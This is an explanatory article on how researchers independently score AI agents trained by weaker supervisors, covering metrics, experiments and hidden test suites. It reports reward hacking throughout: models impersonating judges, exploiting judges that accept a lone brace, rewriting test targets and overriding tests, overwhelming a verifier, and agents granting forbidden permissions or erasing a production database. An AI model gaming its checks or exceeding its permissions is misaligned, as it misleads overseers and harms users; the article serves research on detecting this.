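# Sources of ground truth for scoring agents trained under weak supervision

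## What does it mean to score an agent independently of its weak supervisor?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's database. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. Under weak supervision, the scores (or the demonstrations that the agent copies) come from a model or person less capable than the agent. Researchers study this because they expect people to become the weaker supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any human could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the request.

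For example, a small model (the weak supervisor) might grade code written by a larger model (the strong agent). The agent receives a bug report, reads the repository, edits some files and submits a patch. The supervisor reads the report and the patch and returns a training reward between 0 and 1. During training, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the developer would like to conclude that the agent now fixes more bugs.

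A rising reward does not by itself show that the agent is fixing more bugs, because the reward also rises when the agent writes more patches that the small model mistakes for fixes. More grading by the same model does not help, because its mistakes do not average out as random noise would. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out, training favours the attempts that scored well, including those where the supervisor erred in the agent's favour, so a mistake that was rare at the start can become common.

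*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports a case in which the AI judge was strong rather than weak. Two trained versions of a coding model produced many programs with invalid syntax but kept high judge-based scores. Missing records prevented the researchers from finding the cause, so the case doesn't prove that training taught the model to game the judge. A syntax check, one of the easiest independent tests to run, would have exposed the problem immediately.

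Correctness can also improve without a matching rise in approval. In one experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) rewarded a model for correct answers and passing unit tests instead of for human approval. Correctness went up, but approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who measured only approval would have missed much of the improvement.

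### The experimental arrangement

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by picking a task where the truth is available, withholding that ground truth from the supervisor and from training, and using it only to score the agent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed, reads each solution without the reference answer and votes eight times on whether it is correct. The average vote is the reward. A separate program compares the final answer with the reference, and the experimenters use the result only in their graphs.

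The experimenters deliberately withhold the reference answers from training so that the mathematics problems can stand in for tasks such as open-ended research, where no answer key exists. In a real training problem, anyone who had reference answers would train on them. Applying the results to tasks without an answer key assumes that they carry over from checkable tasks, and the experiment cannot test that assumption.

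The ground truth must be withheld from both the supervisor and the training process. A supervisor that sees it is no longer weak, and once it enters training it becomes another target for the agent to optimize. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) calls the withheld check a "hidden anchor" and keeps it out of every prompt and training signal. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a weak agent explores simulated shops, laboratories and households, and the environment's own success score marks which of its attempts the strong agent should learn from. This is a reasonable way to study learning from a clumsy teacher, but because the success scores are true, it doesn't show what happens when the teacher's judgments are wrong.

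In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people try to train or steer the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) worked out the proposal in detail and reported a first, simplified version of the experiment. It used existing answer keys in place of experts, with 100 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. Participants who could question an unreliable chat model beat the model alone by about ten percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. Using answer keys made the experiment much easier to run but lost some precision, because researchers can't use them to measure how well the model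 would have done if experts had trained it.

Burns and colleagues also replaced the ordinary people, using a small model as the supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, then had it label examples it had not seen. They fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels and, for comparison, another copy of the large model on correct ones. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

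Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup may make weak supervision look more effective than it is. Future models will probably know human errors well and find them easy to copy, whereas today's large models may not already know how a small model errs. The large models had also been trained on plenty of human-level work, so they had already seen examples of the skill that weak supervision had to draw out. Both concerns apply equally to agents built on such models.

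### Performance gap recovered and the over-reward gap

The large model trained on correct labels is the ceiling run: the same strong model, trained on ground truth. With it, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the supervisor's own score on the task, "student" is the score of the strong model it trained, and "ceiling" is the score of the ceiling run, all measured against ground truth. Suppose the small model in the bug-fixing example can fix 40% of the bugs, the agent it trained fixes 55%, and a copy trained on real test results fixes 70%. PGR is then (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the agent does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as the ceiling run. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses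 the same formula. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use PGR to grade AI agents that invent weak-to-strong training methods. They removed all labels from the agents' workspace and had a remote server return the score.

PGR depends heavily on which accuracies are used as its floor and ceiling. Kenton and colleagues report that their best method, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge votes, recovered about 45% of the gap. They set the floor at 0.726, the best accuracy achieved by plain training on the judge's votes. The critic method reached 0.747 and the ceiling run 0.773. The original formula uses the judge's own accuracy, 0.667, as the floor, which would raise the same run's PGR to about 76%.

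The ceiling is itself a trained model, so a student can outperform it. In Ye and colleagues' simulated laboratory, the weak agent's average reward was 41.2, the ceiling's was 56.9 and the best student's was 58.2, giving a PGR of 1.08. Without a ceiling run, it is hard to tell whether weak supervision caused a disappointing result. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with AI judges, most of them larger than the model they judged, and accuracy on unseen problems stayed flat or fell. Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' reward was at fault in its case. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even from correct answers, so its failure to improve is little evidence about the judges.

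PGR measures what the agent can do, while the over-reward gap measures how much the supervisor overstates it. The over-reward gap is the supervisor's average reward minus the true success rate on the same attempts. Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes 200 attempts after training, and the supervisor, now giving only 0 or 1, accepts 180 of them. Hidden tests show that 110 of the 200 work. The average reward is 0.90 and the success rate is 0.55, so the over-reward gap is 0.35. An agent can therefore recover half of the performance gap while its supervisor badly overrates it.

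Zhou, who calls the same quantity the judge–truth gap, splits it into its parts. If *s* is the true success rate, *a* the share of failures that the supervisor accepts and *r* the share of successes that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1 - s)\,a - s\,r$$

In the example, the supervisor accepts 72 of the 90 failures and rejects 2 of the 110 successes, so the gap is again (72 − 2) / 200 = 0.35. The gap can never exceed 1 − *s*, so over-reward must be small when the agent nearly always succeeds. A gap of zero does not show that the supervisor judges well, since a supervisor that accepts 45 failures and rejects 45 successes also has a gap of zero. Kenton and colleagues therefore also track how well the judge's individual verdicts match the truth.

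Wahi notes that the subtraction requires reward and truth to be on a common scale. It also needs a starting value. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate whether finished patches, written by the same model, were correct. On 100 software tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Nobody had trained the patch writer against those estimates, so a gap of 38 points can exist before training exploits the supervisor's errors. Wahi therefore suggests subtracting the untrained model's gap. If the bug-fixing agent began with an average reward of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.50, its gap grew from 0.10 to 0.35, and only the increase of 0.25 is due to training. Experiments that train against AI judges have found similar growth, with reward rising while accuracy stays flat or falls.

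### What changes when the task has many steps

Scoring an answer to a mathematics problem means comparing it with the correct answer, a short string. An agent's success often depends on something other than its answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (or trajectory), which is the full record of what an agent did and observed, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A supervisor that reads only the closing message is grading the agent's claim about the outcome.

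A task may also have several correct solutions, including some its designer didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected solution would have, but the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure.

An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures actions that help with a harmless task but that the user never authorised, and cites a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased a company's production database and its backup during a migration. *NFTBench* (2026) compares ways of grading agents that trade digital ownership tokens. Among 3,195 recorded attempts, a check of the goal and the final state accepted 63 that a grader with access to the whole trajectory rejected, 43 of them because the agent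 had granted permissions that the task forbade. Success may therefore mean reaching the required state, or reaching it by acceptable means, and an experimenter has to choose between these definitions before picking a ground truth.

### Four sources of ground truth

Researchers get ground truth about agents from four main sources. A hidden test suite is a set of tests that the experimenter runs on the finished code and that neither the agent nor the supervisor ever sees. *SpecBench* (2026), for instance, pairs visible tests of single features with hidden tests that require the features to work together. A final-state check is a program that compares the environment after the agent stops, such as a row in an airline's database, with the state the task required. In an expert audit, qualified people judge a sample of trajectories or finished work. A planted answer is a fact, bug or behaviour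 that the maker of a task inserted and therefore knows.

| Source | What it observes | When the truth is fixed | Who must be competent | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test suite | What the finished code does on chosen inputs | Before the attempt, when someone writes the tests | The test writer, who must turn the specification into checks | Low: a run of the tests |
| Final-state check | Files, database rows and settings after the agent stops | Before the attempt, when someone specifies the required state | The task maker, who must foresee every acceptable end state | Low: a comparison, plus a fresh environment |
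| Expert audit | The trajectory, the finished work or both | After the attempt, when the expert decides | The expert, on every attempt in the sample | High: hours of skilled work |
| Planted answer | Whether the agent's output matches what the maker planted | When the maker builds the task | The maker, who must keep the answer from leaking | Low: a comparison with a known answer |

Unlike the other sources in this table, expert audits establish the ground truth after the agent has finished its work. An expert can credit a solution that nobody foresaw, such as the loophole in the airline's policy, but may also read the agent's own account of its work before judging it. Tests, state checks and planted answers are fixed in advance, so the agent can't change them by writing persuasively.

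Someone who writes a task with a planted answer needs less skill than the agent does. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) builds professional tasks around private conventions, such as an arbitrary threshold a company uses internally. Whoever invented the threshold can check an answer against it at a glance, even if they couldn't do the task the way the agent does.

Every source of ground truth has two kinds of error. A false pass is a failed attempt that the ground truth counts as a success, and a false fail is a successful attempt that it counts as a failure. In program tests, the standard cases are a wrong solution that passes and a correct one that fails (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). Some studies use these terms for the supervisor's errors instead. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a judge's "false-pass rate" measured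 against the environment's own reward, which corresponds to *a* in the formula for the over-reward gap. A false pass in the ground truth is an error in the environment's reward itself, so comparing the judge with that reward cannot reveal it. If ten of the 110 patches that passed the hidden tests were false passes, the agent's success rate would be 0.50 and the over-reward gap 0.40. PGR would also change, by an amount that depends on the errors in all three of its scores.

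## What has independent scoring shown about agents trained by weak supervisors?

Most experiments that record ground truth during weakly supervised training score single answers, usually to mathematics problems. The supervisor's reward typically rises while accuracy stalls or falls, and the size of the gap depends on the supervisor. Very few experiments have followed agents through many steps in a working environment, and those depart from the ideal setup, for instance by using a judge about as large as the agent.

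### Mathematics solutions graded by a weaker judge

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the trained model starts slightly less accurate than its smaller judge but soon overtakes it. If training continues on the judge's votes alone, the model's accuracy peaks and then declines while its reward keeps rising.

Kenton and colleagues treat each of the judge's verdicts as a prediction that the final answer is correct, and compute the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure of agreement between predictions and truth:

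$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

For the bug-fixing agent whose supervisor accepted 72 of 90 failed patches and rejected 2 of 110 working ones, the MCC is (108 × 18 − 72 × 2) / √(180 × 110 × 90 × 20), or about 0.30. Suppose that before training the same supervisor had accepted 95 of 100 working patches and 25 of 100 failed ones, for an MCC of about 0.71. The supervisor has not changed, and the agent succeeds slightly more often than before, but the agent's failures have become much harder for the supervisor to catch. MCC also reflects errors that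 cancel out in the over-reward gap. A supervisor that accepts 45 of the 90 failures and rejects 45 of the 110 successes has an over-reward gap of zero but an MCC of only 0.09.

Because the judge's weights never change, a fall in its MCC during training must come from changes in the solutions it reads, so Kenton and colleagues define such a fall as reward hacking. This definition is slightly too broad, because MCC would also fall if the model stopped making obvious mistakes and made only subtle ones, even if it wasn't exploiting the judge.

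That innocent explanation doesn't fit the run that used only the judge's votes, because accuracy also fell and the solutions changed. The model began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

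When a critic argued against each solution before the vote, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The reported PGR of 45% for this method takes the best accuracy of the run without a critic as its floor:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

If the floor were the judge's own accuracy, 0.667, even the run without a critic would at its peak recover about 56% of the gap.

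Finding a peak also requires ground truth. Without reference answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and might stop the run that had no critic long after its accuracy had started to decline. The 45% figure doesn't reflect this. Kenton and colleagues consider the critic run's sustained accuracy more important in practice than its peak being two percentage points higher.

Some plausible remedies did badly when the experimenters checked the results against ground truth. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

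Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, which made hacking start sooner. When the solver could rebut the critic, accuracy recovered to nearly the level of the standard judge with a critic, although the critic often invented quotations and the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters. All of these results are based only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as a success.

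### A control run on true labels

Accuracy that stays flat during training is harder to interpret than accuracy that falls, because the model may be unable to learn from any reward. In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, a control run on true labels showed that the judges' reward caused the flat accuracy in the larger of two models. The cause remained unclear for the smaller model.

Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges read each solution without the reference answer. Acceptance of answers to 200 held-out problems rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while no pairing's average accuracy gained more than 0.04 at any evaluation. These six pairings cover most of the range:

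| Judge | Trained model | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

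The accepted errors can be obvious. In one solution that the 7B judge approved, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

When Wang trained on true labels instead, the larger model gained 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller model gained 0.022, but its interval (−0.015 to 0.059) includes zero. The weakest judges still caused its fall to 0.09 and 0.02, because 150 steps of training on true labels left it at 0.32.

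A developer who checked only the attempts made during training would have seen better results. The share of correct training attempts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller model under the 7B judge, it rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.47. In the pairings that Wang checked, most of this rise came from what Wang calls sampling sharpening, in which the model gives its most probable answer more often. During training, a model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities, so its attempts differ. For the main held-out test, Wang had the model always take the most probable word. Suppose the most probable answer to a problem is correct, but random picks reach it only 40% of the time. If training raises that to 90%, the accuracy of random attempts at that problem more than doubles, even though the most probable answer is the same as before.

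Wang tested this explanation by scoring the models' randomly sampled answers and their most probable answers after 50 training steps with the 3B judge. Accuracy on the sampled answers had risen by 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. Accuracy on the most probable answers had changed by 0.004 and 0.035, neither distinguishable from zero. Early training on true labels produced the same pattern, so sharpening is not in itself a sign of hacking. It may even be useful, since it makes a model that samples its answers in use more reliable. But it doesn't show that the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

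The comparison between judges also bears on what "weak" should mean. Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. In Wang's experiments, how deeply training fooled a judge correlated with the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 0.5B model fooled the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B model fooled the 7B judge, although the 3B judge had the larger lead over the model it graded. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question. In eleven of them, the judge was at least as large as the model it graded, and in the other, the smaller judge solved about as many problems as the model did.

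### Which of a judge's errors training finds

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined how well thorough tests of a judge before training predict what training will exploit. The answer affects whether the agent still needs to be scored afterward. The paper's judges have an easier task than those of Kenton and Wang, since they compare each answer with the reference. Some still accept worthless responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A separate program checks whether each answer is correct, and its results don't affect the reward.

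A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. Two related judges scored 0.979 and 0.933 when grading the model's normal attempts. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

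Lyu and colleagues got much better predictions from a quantity they call exposure. It is the number of rewarded responses that a loophole should bring in at each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

A loophole's exposure is *N* × *p* × FPR, where *N* is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), *p* is how often the model produces the worthless response before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A response that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model exploited the loophole with the highest exposure first, and in no main run did it learn to exploit a loophole with an exposure below 1.92. But exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three further runs with two inserted loopholes, the second began with an exposure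 between 0.89 and 1.46 and still replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the second more often, which gave it the advantage once most of the model's responses used the first.

The model produced responses that exploited the loopholes only 19 times in 174,760 attempts on its own, so the researchers added such responses to its earlier fine-tuning data. Their experiment is good evidence about which loophole a model settles on once it has come across several, but we can't infer much from it about how often a model would come across them unaided.

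Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, those the untrained model solved once or twice in eight tries. It appeared in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with inserted loopholes and in none of 12 on easy ones. The training algorithm helps to explain this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wang and Park also used, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, measured in standard deviations. With eight attempts of which the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted attempt receives the weight

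$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted attempt has a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a problem that the model can rarely solve, a worthless response that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. Developers who want weak supervision to teach a model new skills would be training on problems of this kind.

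Some training schemes use no separate supervisor. Under majority voting, the model answers a question several times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer receives the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with one based on true answers. When trained with majority voting on science questions, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model that gave the same answer to everything would always receive it. Only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting.

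Models can often learn well even when many of the reference answers are wrong. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on reference answers they had deliberately corrupted by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well on later tests as with clean answers, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. A likely reason is that each corrupted answer rewards one particular mistake on one question. By contrast, majority voting and a persuadable judge favor habits that earn reward on many questions, so training can reinforce those habits.

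### A coding team paid by a smaller monitor

All of the results above concern single answers. The closest case for coding agents is Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a solo student project for a Stanford course. Park told Llama-3.1-8B agents that their group chat was private, then had them solve short programming tasks in it over up to eight turns. A fixed Llama-3.2-3B monitor read the chat and the final code and gave a reward between 0 and 1. A sandbox ran the real unit tests, and Park logged the results but did not use them in training.

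Park compared a single agent with teams of three that shared the reward in different ways. Under the joint rule, every agent received the team's full reward. Under individual grading, the monitor also scored each agent's contribution separately. Under the counterfactual rule, Park regenerated one agent's contribution, left the others as they were, and credited that agent with the resulting difference in the monitor's score. After 240 training steps, the agents attempted 50 held-out tasks:

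| Arrangement | True pass rate | Monitor's reward | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, joint reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The values are averages over five training runs, and the margins are standard errors. The counterfactual team came third by the monitor's reward and first by the unit tests.

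The monitor erred almost entirely in the agents' favour. It gave failing programs an average of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave working ones. It gave failing code at least 0.5 on 40.5% of all held-out tasks, and gave working code less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. One program meant to count how often a piece of text occurs missed overlapping occurrences but still earned 0.8. The monitor justified another high score for failing code by praising the team's discussion and peer review. The record of multi-step work can therefore inflate a supervisor's score, a weakness that doesn't arise when the supervisor sees only a bare answer.

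Park presents the advantage of counterfactual credit as growing with training, but the numbers barely support this. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grading, so the advantage grew only from 0.21 to 0.22. Park did not score the agents on the held-out tasks before training, so the gaps include any excess reward the monitor would have given from the start. The project also lacks a run rewarded by the unit tests. Pass rates on the training tasks rose by 0.15 for the joint team and 0.13 for the counterfactual team, while held-out pass rates stayed flat or fell in the second half of training. Without a control run like Wang's, it is unclear how much better these agents could have become on unfamiliar tasks.

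The experiment is also small, with one pair of models and one type of task. The agents could talk and submit code, but they had no repository to explore or program to operate.

### Agents in interactive environments

Ye and colleagues studied agents that do act in an environment, and their results are much more favourable to weak supervision. A Llama-2-7B agent learned from expert demonstrations, then attempted each task several times. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree, showing where good and bad attempts diverged. They searched the tree to assemble the most promising sequence of actions, and trained the stronger Llama-2-13B to copy it.

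In the simulated shop, the weak agent's average reward was 47.1, the student's was 56.9 and the ceiling run's was 58.3, for a PGR of about 0.88. In the simulated household, the corresponding scores were 44.8, 57.5 and 59.0, for a PGR of about 0.89. The student also beat a copy of the 13B model trained directly on the expert demonstrations, which scored 51.0 in the shop and 51.5 in the household.

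The choice of ground truth changes the result even within one environment. In the shop, the student's success rate was 99.0%, compared with 87.0% for the weak agent and 96.5% for the ceiling run, which gives a PGR of 1.26 instead of 0.88. Success rate and reward can differ because an agent can complete a purchase but earn only half the reward if the product doesn't fully meet the request. Both results are for a student that learned from attempts the environment had graded correctly.

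Even fewer experiments use a fallible judge to reward an agent in a working environment and also check the results independently. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open challenge. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say they believe they are the first to train such agents on a model's verdicts instead of the environment's own rules and to compare the two.

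Wan and colleagues trained agents on tasks in a web browser, presentation software and an operating system, all from the OSWorld benchmark. Both the judge that supplied the reward and OSWorld's rule-based check scored every training attempt. They tested their own judge, SeekJudge, and two earlier ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives results for the agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three kinds of task. Rises and over-reward gaps are in percentage points, with the rule-based check as the ground truth.

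| Source of reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rules' pass rate | Over-reward gap, start → end | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 → 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 → 12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 → 17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 → −13.9 | 25.6% |

Before training, CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the rules did, so a developer testing it then might have worried that it was too harsh. After 75 training steps, it passed many more than the rules did, and the agent's improvement measured by the rules was only about a sixth of that measured by CUAJudge. OS-Themis remained stricter than the rules throughout, but the agent trained with it did no better on the test tasks than the one trained with CUAJudge, so avoiding over-reward was not enough to train the agent well.

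Across two base models and three kinds of task, the agents trained on SeekJudge had an average success rate on test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than those trained on the rules themselves, with a standard error of about 1.2. The agents trained on the rules did best on the training tasks and may have overfitted to them, since each kind of task had only 12 to 24. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, which they could not explain: training on true answers produced a larger gap between training and validation reward than training on a judge did.

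SeekJudge had some help from the ground truth, because Wan and colleagues calibrated its scores before training on about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rules. In one setting they instead used a calibration based on none of the agent's attempts, and success on test tasks fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% from training on the rules. SeekJudge is also not a weaker supervisor in the usual sense, since its model has 9 billion parameters and the agents' models have 7 or 8 billion. The rules are sometimes wrong too, so some of the unconfirmed improvement may have been real.

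*OSReward* (2026) compared many judges with human verdicts on recorded attempts from four computing platforms. The judges' main error was accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they relied more on the agent's written account than on what the screen showed. This is a likely source of over-reward in this kind of work, since training on such a judge can reward an agent for describing an incomplete task as finished.

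The other evidence on multi-step tasks comes from individual examples. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had finished a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had often marked the task as finished too early, and training reinforced whatever the robot was doing at those moments.

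*Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned during training to exploit the benchmark's own verifier, which used a language model for some of its checks. On search tasks that needed only one action that changed the environment, the agent learned to fill that action with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model and led it to accept failed attempts. The developers stopped the exploit in later runs by adding a check on the style of the agent's output.

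## What do hidden test suites catch, and what do they miss?

Hidden tests are good at catching programs that work only on the examples the agent could practise on. They miss faults that the test writer didn't think of, and they can reject correct code that differs from the writer's solution. Both kinds of error occur even in the most widely used coding benchmarks.

### From specification to pass rate

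A specification describes in ordinary language what a program should do. A test writer turns it into tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. The agent receives the specification and often some visible tests, which it can run any number of times while revising its code. When it stops, the experimenter copies the code into a fresh environment, runs the hidden tests and records how many pass.

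The fresh environment is necessary because an agent that can edit its code can often edit the tests too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models edit both a file containing an arithmetic puzzle and a file containing its test. Models earned the reward by passing the test, even if they had rewritten it. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle but did not use the result in training.

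A small model had to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote an expression that equals 175, then changed the target to 175. A larger model first learned from demonstrations, about 1.2% of which showed cheating. After reinforcement learning, it earned the reward in 96.3% of its final attempts by overriding the test instead of solving the puzzle. Both tricks fail in a clean rerun if the experimenter restores both the original puzzle and the original test.

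Some benchmarks count a task as solved only if every hidden test passes, and report the share of tasks solved. Others report the share of tests passed on each task. A program that passes 10 of 11 hidden tests scores 0 under the first rule and 0.91 under the second. The over-reward gap uses the success rate, which only the first rule gives, so an experimenter who uses partial scores needs a supervisor whose reward also measures partial success.

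### Tests taken from real code changes

Writing tests by hand for hundreds of repositories would be a lot of work, so many benchmarks take them from the history of open-source projects. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task starts from an issue (a problem report) that a Python project's developers resolved with a pull request, a proposed change that contained both the new code and new or updated tests.

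The benchmark separates these parts, as Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the change. It doesn't receive the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch, or their tests. Once the agent has submitted its patch, the benchmark applies it and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass** tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed.
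- **Pass-to-pass** tests worked before the change and should still work afterward.

The task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one of the pass-to-pass tests therefore scores zero.

Benchmark builders can check automatically that the tests detect the bug. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline in which the tests must fail on the old repository and pass once the developers' fix is applied. This check shows that the tests distinguish the buggy code from one particular fix, but not that they would accept a different correct fix or reject a partial one.

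Two later benchmarks follow the same design. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each candidate. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### When features have to work together

*SpecBench* uses tests written for the purpose instead of tests from a project's history. Its 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, mostly of single features, and 93 hidden ones that combine features. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

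$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The database task shows how a large difference can arise. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the visible tests cover its main operations separately. JOIN combines rows from two tables, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. A hidden test might combine them in a query like this one, which lists the departments with more than five employees:

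```sql
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

*SpecBench* describes an agent that wrote separate code for each SQL operation. Its GROUP BY code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, so queries that combined GROUP BY with a join failed. The program passed all 15 visible tests but only 35% of the 11 hidden ones, or about four, a gap of 65 percentage points. With so few hidden tests, each one changes the gap by about nine points.

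These agents had not been trained on the visible tests, but they ran them while they worked, and a search procedure used the scores to choose which version of the program to develop further. That was enough to produce large gaps between visible and hidden pass rates. All the models passed close to 100% of the visible tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish them, but their hidden pass rates differed widely, with weaker models generally doing worse.

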